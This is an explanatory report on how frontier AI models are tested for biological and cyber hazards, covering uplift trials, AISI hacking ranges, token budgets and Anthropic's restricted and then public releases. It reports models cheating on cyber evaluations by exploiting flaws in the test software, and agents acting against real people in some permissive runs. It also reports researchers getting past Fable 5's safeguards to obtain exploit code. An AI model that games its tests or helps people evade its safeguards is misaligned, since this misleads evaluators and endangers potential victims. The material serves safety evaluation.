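CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain one and use it with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The thresholds therefore differ in who the user is and how severe the harm is, as well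 as in what the model can do.

Anthropic ran two uplift trials on a version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. In one, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The best protocol still had two critical failures.

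The size of the benefit depends on which response is measured. The new model clearly reduced critical failures, but no group produced a complete protocol. The trained biologists apparently added little, because Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures in five runs without a human partner. But the samples were very small. Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, had done better than it with an average of 5.6 critical failures, although its users could spread their 16 hours of work over four days and the later groups had three.

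In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided to treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, and a 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign of CB-2.

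Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, and it applied classifiers and access controls, as it had to earlier models with similar abilities. Taking these safeguards into account, it rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". The company could judge this risk without settling whether the model had the capabilities that CB-1 describes.

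Anthropic also concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. The company admitted that a literal reading of "significant help" would already put Mythos Preview and many other models over CB-2, since they make scientists more productive in general. It said it was measuring something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording. Until it does, whether a model crosses the threshold depends a good deal on how the company reads its own policy.

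### What no successes among 75 people can rule out

If 75 novices use a model to attempt a dangerous procedure and none succeeds, their chance of success could still be about 4%. If each person's chance is p, the probability that all 75 fail is (1 − p)^75. This is 5% when p is 3.9%, so 3.9% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of people gives approximately the same bound. If the true chance were 1%, all 75 would fail nearly half the time.

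A chance of success of up to 4% matters when millions of people get the model. Suppose ten million people get it, 100 of them attempt the procedure and no safeguard stops them. The trial result is compatible with a 4% chance, at which about four would succeed, and with a chance of one in 100,000, at which almost certainly none would.

About 3,000 people would have to try and fail to lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1%, and about 300,000 to lower it to one in 100,000. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay by one of its researchers for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the same cost per person, a trial with 3,000 people would cost about $37 million. Toxicologists faced the same limit with their 24,000 animals. The bound also applies only to people like the participants, with the same model, tools and time.

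In the actual trial, some people in both groups succeeded, so the relevant bound is on the difference between the groups' success rates. The data are consistent with models raising completion of the core tasks by as much as 6.9 percentage points, or about seven more completions per 100 people who tried.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Most behavioural scientists try mainly to avoid false alarms, but in safety evaluation it is worse to miss a real effect. They want researchers to choose in advance the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and to claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large. The proposal resembles the move from the no-observed-adverse-effect level to the benchmark dose, because both changes stop a small, noisy study from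 looking reassuring.

They measure uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, and suggest a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting. By that standard, the 2025 trial is fairly reassuring about the models it tested. The confidence interval for the ratio on the core tasks ends at 2.62, so a fivefold increase is unlikely. But a ratio doesn't show the absolute size of a change. A fivefold rise from one in a million to five in a million may hardly matter, while a twofold rise from 20% to 40% could be very serious. The formula N × m × s × u uses the difference in success rates instead. Ratios are also unstable when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without the model and one person succeeds with it, the measured ratio is infinite.

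### Is there a safe level of capability?

If models had a safe threshold, a developer could release any model below it without worrying much about who would use it. The most natural argument for such a threshold is that making a biological weapon involves many steps, and a model that can't help with the hardest step may be of little use. The same argument implies that the danger could rise suddenly once a model can help with that step.

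Suppose a procedure has five steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first four but only a 1% chance at the fifth. The chance of completing the procedure is about 0.7%. A model that guarantees success on the first four steps raises this only to 1%, a difference too small for a trial with 75 people per group to detect reliably. A model that instead raises the chance of success on the fifth step to 90% brings the overall chance to 59%. A developer who tested only the first model would see a flat dose-response curve and might mistake it for a safe region.

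So it matters a great deal which step is the bottleneck. Many people concluded from the 2025 trial that the bottleneck was manual skill, which models can't easily teach through text. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and participants who had models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

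A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, points to a different explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also develops biology tests for AI models, worked with RAND researchers to review the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They examined a decision in the DNA task that people make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group appeared to have made it correctly, and 12 of those completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable approach in their last attempt, so the success rate in the hands-on stage was up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Some of the other 27 might have failed in the lab anyway, but wrong advice from the models was clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no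 longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The 2025 trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher.

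There is still a good argument that the difficulty of obtaining materials limits the danger. The trial supplied a laboratory, equipment and reagents, so it didn't measure how many novices would have obtained them alone. Anthropic also lists acquiring materials among the obstacles that are hard to measure. If the 1% step in the invented example is obtaining a material that suppliers control, better advice on the other steps can't raise the overall chance above 1%. That limit depends on the suppliers' checks, though, and would weaken if a model helped people get around them.

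A threshold for one person would not give a safe level for a population. Someone who already has most of the skills may need only a little help, and among ten million users, a few are likely to be in that position. The 1983 committee made this point about individual differences, and it applies more strongly to a model that anyone can use.

Toxicologists would deal with the doubt by adding a safety factor, and Anthropic's protocol trial has something like one. The company treats an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable, even though one is enough to ruin the procedure, so it can react before a typical protocol would work. But toxicologists can check their factors of ten against data on differences between species and between people. Nobody has comparable data on how trial results carry over to real attackers, so the size of Anthropic's margin is a matter of judgement.

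Any such margin shrinks with time. The researcher writing for METR notes that four frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and that its results appeared six months after it ended. The researcher proposes a laboratory trial about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, but only where a developer can tighten the safeguards after release if the results are worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores. But benchmarks misled people about the 2025 models, which beat experts on biology questions and then barely helped novices in the laboratory. It would take several more trials before anyone could rely on such predictions.

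### From completed tasks to harm

Causing harm takes much more than completing a task in a trial. The participants worked on separate tasks with harmless materials, and nobody was trying to stop them. An attacker would have to obtain the materials unnoticed, make the process work from start to finish with a dangerous agent, and then infect people. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one in 50 completed laboratory procedures leads to an outbreak. A model that raises completion by five percentage points then raises the chance of an outbreak per attempt by only 0.1 points, and the formula should use this smaller number as u. Completion rates also don't measure how severe the harm would be.

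Parry and colleagues tried to estimate the connection between trial results and risk by asking forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. They then asked how the forecasts would change if a future trial found more uplift. The median forecast started at 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% for a trial in which 5% of people completed the core tasks without models and 25% with them, and to 1.3% for one in which half of the participants succeeded. The forecast risk rose much more slowly than the completion rate, which makes sense if part of the risk comes from accidents and from groups that are already competent.

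These forecasts are opinions, and they varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of such an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. Three months later, after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range was much narrower and the median had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%.

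## Cyber ranges: how tools, budget and defences change the measured hazard

An AI model can attack a computer network by itself, so testers can measure its hacking ability without recruiting people to use it. They often use a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent (a model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result) tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range in every completed run. The models faced no safeguards or security staff, and they could use tens of millions of tokens. Before treating such a score as the model's hazard, a developer needs to know how much of it depends on those conditions.

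### The Last Ones

AISI's simpler hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They test skills separately, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models could carry out such a chain. It simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish.

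AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the three successful runs each reached step 32, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Much of the improvement therefore came from the three runs that completed the attack.

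AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its development, which completed 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the nine successes were spread at random across the 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no earlier model had solved.

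| Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 steps on average; 3 of 10 attempts complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts complete |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 attempts complete (published accounts differ) |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | About level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly the whole attack |

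The last two rows come from a comparison that AISI published in July 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's ranges. AISI treats this gap as weaker evidence than its results on narrower tasks because it has so few ranges. A range score also doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it had the skill but lost track of its plan over a long attack.

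### Steps completed against tokens spent

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones and plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens used. Models completed more steps as they used more tokens, and the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Results beyond 10 million tokens are less certain for some older models, because AISI had 15 runs of each up to that point and only five that went further.

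AISI researchers looked more closely at these curves. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how steeply each one was still rising when the budget ran out:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the average percentage of the 32 steps that a model has completed at a given number of tokens, and the slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model averages 50% of the steps by 50 million tokens and 53% by 100 million. The slope is then 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points, and the model would probably have completed more steps with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if its slope is below one point. On The Last Ones, this means the final 50 million tokens added less than a tenth of a step.

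Three of the five models examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for different reasons. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Most of these scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models could achieve with more tokens.

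Both ends of the curve are useful for a release decision. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high end indicates what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low end indicates what someone with few resources could achieve. A score at a single budget describes at most one of these attackers.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. This time AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

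Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of Windows accounts. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. A model started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools, and had no login details for the network. Its goal was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research section's administrator password, and so gain control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave it no other guidance.

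In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI presents these results as evidence of a rapid advance in cyber capability since April and considers them consistent with the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

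Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same kind of calculation that gave 3.9% for 75 failed novices. There is much more doubt about how well success on Zero Energy predicts success on another network. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison and then failed every time on Zero Energy, so its apparent hazard depended heavily on the target.

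### What the test conditions mean for a real network

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Disabling them was the right choice for identifying a hazard, because a model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that can't. The results apply most directly to someone who has already got past the safeguards or has permission to use the model without them. They give no information about s, the chance that the safeguards fail, in the formula N × m × s × u. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate isn't enough to determine s either, because real attackers can rephrase a request and try again,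 and OpenAI can spot suspicious accounts and restrict them.

The range does not fully determine u either, because AISI measured what the models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. A professional who could have broken into the same network anyway would do it faster and at lower cost with a model's help, while a novice might become able to do it for the first time.

Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and the perfect scores don't show how much that matters. If security staff on a real network had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack, one lasting 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 20% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. The two Astra models, which had identical scores on the range, would then differ nearly twentyfold in their chance of going unnoticed.

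The 10% figure is invented, and a real attacker could work more slowly or hide its activity. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. If those tests are representative, GPT-6 Astra is better at attacking networks than GPT-5.6 Sol but not much better at avoiding detection.

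Without defenders, a failed attempt also has no consequences. The Last Ones did not penalise actions that would trigger a security alert. If a model has a 30% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, and failures don't affect later attempts, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 97% chance in ten. On a monitored network, staff could respond to the first failed attempt by closing the route, which would make later attempts less likely to work.

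In Zero Energy, a router error in AISI's set-up let models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but AISI considers that they effectively began with a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

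The chance of a successful attack from outside is the chance of gaining a foothold multiplied by the chance of taking over from there. If an attacker gains a foothold in one attempt out of five and always succeeds afterwards, the overall chance is 20%. Zero Energy provides good evidence about the second probability but little about the first. The result is still worrying for companies, because an attacker can get a foothold in other ways, such as by tricking an employee into giving up a password. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

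Several smaller conditions also affect the comparison with a real network, and they don't all push in the same direction.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off | Higher than on a network that uses it |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Higher than on a fully updated network |
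| The models had no internet access | Lower, since they couldn't look up research or download tools |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since it offered fewer ways in but less to search |

GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network every time. Irregular, which tested the model on real systems, concluded that it could pose a meaningful risk to them but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's FrontierCyber test, as its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it, uses current products that keep their production defences and contain no planted bugs. The two organisations used different targets, starting positions and goals, and probably different budgets, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Saying that a model can attack hardened systems is too vague to describe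 a hazard unless the tester specifies which defences were in place.

### Absolute and reachable capability

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes absolute capability, which is what a system could do with unlimited affordances, from reachable capability, which is what it can do starting from the affordances it has. The two are closely connected in hacking, because an agent that steals a password can use this new affordance to get others. A developer who gives an agent access to one machine may in effect have given it access to the whole network.

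*The Loss of Control Playbook* later used the same definition of affordances to propose limits on what AI systems can access. AISI's token experiments go further by measuring how capability changes as a single affordance increases. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report capability as a function of the computing budget, not as a single number.

The Zero Energy results show how much a token budget can change a score. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median run's price of about $2.30 per million tokens, $50 pays for roughly 22 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, as it did for some older models on The Last Ones, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed all 12 runs and scored 0% instead of 100%.

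Better software around the model can have a similar effect. A long attack eventually fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. McFadyen and colleagues gave their models a tool that replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary written by the model, so the work can continue. They also let models submit another answer after a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts raised the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points when the software showed whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback during an attack, for example when they try to log in with a stolen password.

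Testers can't apply a standard correction for weak elicitation, because the effect of weak elicitation depends on the task and the model. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, although the gain varied widely between models. Nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old budget may miss a growing share of their ability.

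Failing a range is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network parts of the range, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version then solved the range, but its weights were different, so better elicitation can't explain the improvement. AISI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more tokens or different prompts, and that its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it hadn't tuned its set-up for them.

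Elicitation errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a flaw in the test software may score a success without carrying out the intended attack. Testers can't detect this from final scores alone, so they need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

### Generous tests and realistic tests

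Testers can measure a model's hazard by giving it the most generous affordances they can. AISI largely takes this approach. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described its usual "deliberately permissive conditions" as including open internet access and some disabled safety filters, although AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy. In one such permissive test, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The case for permissive testing is that attackers will look for better tools, larger budgets and ways around safeguards, so a developer shouldn't rely on attackers lacking them. Permissive testing also suits hazard identification, since one success is enough to establish that the hazard exists.

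It is hard to say how large the hazard is. A tester could always add more tokens, better software or a skilled human partner, so even a permissive test doesn't measure absolute capability, though people may read it that way. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A permissive test also tends to combine generous resources for the model with a poorly defended target. A developer decides whether a model gets internet access, but a potential victim decides whether to hire security staff, so a developer learns little about the effect of granting internet access from a range without those staff.

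The opposite approach is to test the system as it will be deployed, with its safeguards, tools and spending limits in place. Khlaaf's proposal to define a model's operating conditions before assessing it suggests a similar approach. Such a test is more relevant to a release decision, and it doesn't count harm that the safeguards would have prevented. But a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards stopped it, and the difference matters a great deal if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak.

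A realistic test also goes out of date whenever the deployment changes, such as when the developer adds a tool or raises a spending limit. OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer requests, so a test of the public version would not cover their use. An open-weight model has no single deployment to test, because each person who downloads it chooses the tools and safeguards.

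Neither approach works well alone. The permissive test is better for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, and the realistic one for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. For decisions in between, a tester can vary the conditions one at a time and publish all the results, which is close to a dose-response curve. If AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with safeguards on and off, with and without a foothold, with and without defenders, and at a small and a large token budget, there would be 16 combinations. Twelve runs of each, at $168 a run, would cost about $32,000 in model use, compared with $1.9 million for the 2025 biology trial. Human defenders and new ranges would cost far more. AISI spent five months working on Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

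## Claude Mythos Preview: access limited to vetted defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to just over fifty organisations, and only for defensive security work. Nine weeks later it released a model of at least comparable ability to anyone with an account, with new safeguards. The hazard was roughly the same in both decisions, but Anthropic changed the exposure.

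### From internal use to a restricted release

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff widely use an early version of a model. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems, which it could access once employees started using it. The model passed, and wide internal use began on February 24.

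Testing then showed a large jump in hacking ability. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, it did this in every major operating system and web browser, and one of the flaws had been in the security-focused system OpenBSD for 27 years. In tests on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. This last result is probably the most worrying for a release decision, because it suggests the model could greatly help people who couldn't have attacked the software themselves.

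On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that only partners in a programme called Project Glasswing would get the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restrict use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

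In the formula N × m × s × u, this decision cut N, the number of users, and probably m, the share of them who would attempt an attack. It left the uplift, u, unchanged. Anthropic controlled exposure to the hacking hazard by choosing who could use the model, but controlled exposure to the biological hazard mainly by what users asked. It kept its classifiers for weapons-related requests running for the partners too, with exemptions only for approved users.

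Restricting access also deprived Anthropic of some information. Anthropic normally pays outsiders to find ways past its classifiers and monitors real users for misuse. Because Mythos Preview had so few users, the company planned to base both programmes on its public models.

### A decision the policy did not require

According to a footnote in the system card, where Anthropic reports a model's test results, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force had thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research, but none for hacking.

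The omission partly reflects how Anthropic defines a catastrophe. In the RSP, the word covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Cyberattacks can do enormous damage without being that severe. If a model enabled 200 extra attacks a year, each costing $5 million, the total damage would be $1 billion, but no single attack would count as catastrophic under the policy. Under Anthropic's separate framework for its legal duties, $1 billion of financial damage is enough to count as catastrophic.

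If a policy has no threshold for the hazard that decides a release, it doesn't specify what result would require the developer to hold back or what safeguards must be ready. The overall verdict can also mislead. Anthropic concluded under the RSP that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. It expected the risk from novel biological weapons to stay low even if everyone had the model, though with substantial uncertainty. Someone who read only those conclusions would have had little reason to expect a restricted release.

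Every list of thresholds leaves something out, and Anthropic noticed the danger and acted on it anyway. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) had clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to pause development even where the RSP did not require it. But outsiders can't require a company to use an option it is free to ignore. If Anthropic had decided in April to sell the model to everyone, it would not have broken any hacking threshold in the RSP.

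### Version 3 of the policy

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3 of the RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day that wide internal use of the model began. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had to decide for each model and each type of threat whether the model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", so much of the testing aimed to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. The method resembled the EU's pesticide categories in that a finding about capability led directly to a fixed set of controls.

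Anthropic still has to report which thresholds a model has crossed. Under version 3, it also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significant extra risk. Each report describes what the models can do and are inclined to do, how harm might occur, and which safeguards are in place, and then estimates the remaining risk. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains in the system card or elsewhere how the model changes the analysis. In the terms of the 1983 scheme, the policy has moved from hazard identification towards risk characterisation.

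The new policy also requires Anthropic to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, a judgement that the 1983 scheme left to risk management. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment and that judgement together. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

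Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, describe in detail what the policy lost in version 3. Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied a pause if the protections weren't ready. Version 3 drops that language. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do so alone. Version 3 also removes references to hacking without explanation, although the old policy had listed it only as a capability under active assessment. The new reports depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. Outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and leaves out important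 information.

Anthropic's main defence is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while less careful rivals continue, the rivals set the pace and the careful company loses its influence. Williams and Freund accept much of this. They add that the earlier commitment already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old system also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, which could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3, but on balance they came to prefer openness about constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not keep.

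The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Better reports do not easily answer this criticism, because a fixed rule lets outsiders predict what the company will do when the rule becomes hard to keep, whereas from a Risk Report they mostly learn what it has decided. The reports do have one clear advantage over the old levels, since an assessor can take account of who has access. A rule triggered by capability alone would have required the same protections for Mythos Preview whether it was released to fifty partners or to the world.

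Anthropic has since strengthened some of the procedures. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons, having admitted that the wording was too broad. By July 8 the policy had reached version 3.4.

### Public access through Claude Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version and Mythos 5 as the same model with some safeguards lifted. The model was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and cost less than half as much. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biology researchers.

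| Arrangement | Users | Hacking safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Off | On |
| Planned biology programme | Selected researchers | On | Off |

Fable 5's classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately cautious, and they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of those interruptions must still affect harmless users. If 5% of sessions trigger a classifier and one session in 100,000 is a real attack, at least 4,999 of every 5,000 interruptions are false alarms. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many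 requests. Some business customers disliked this policy.

The case for public release rested on a low value of s, the chance that the safeguards fail. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. This is good evidence, but it has the same limits as the failure of 75 novices in a laboratory. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours. Attackers who spent 10,000 hours in total might then find as many as 30, or none. A single universal jailbreak would raise s for many people at once if its finder shared it. AISI had already made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that it probably couldn't rule such techniques out, and aimed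 to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public release in under three months. The two positions are consistent if the new classifiers work as well as Anthropic believes. The safety of the release depends heavily on these safeguards, because the underlying model had not become any safer.

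### The suspension in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline three days after launch. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred any foreign national from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. Anthropic withdrew the models to comply with a legal order and had not concluded that releasing them was a mistake. Dent's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) reports a different reversal that week, which concerned a policy on the use of Fable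 5 and did not take the model offline.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

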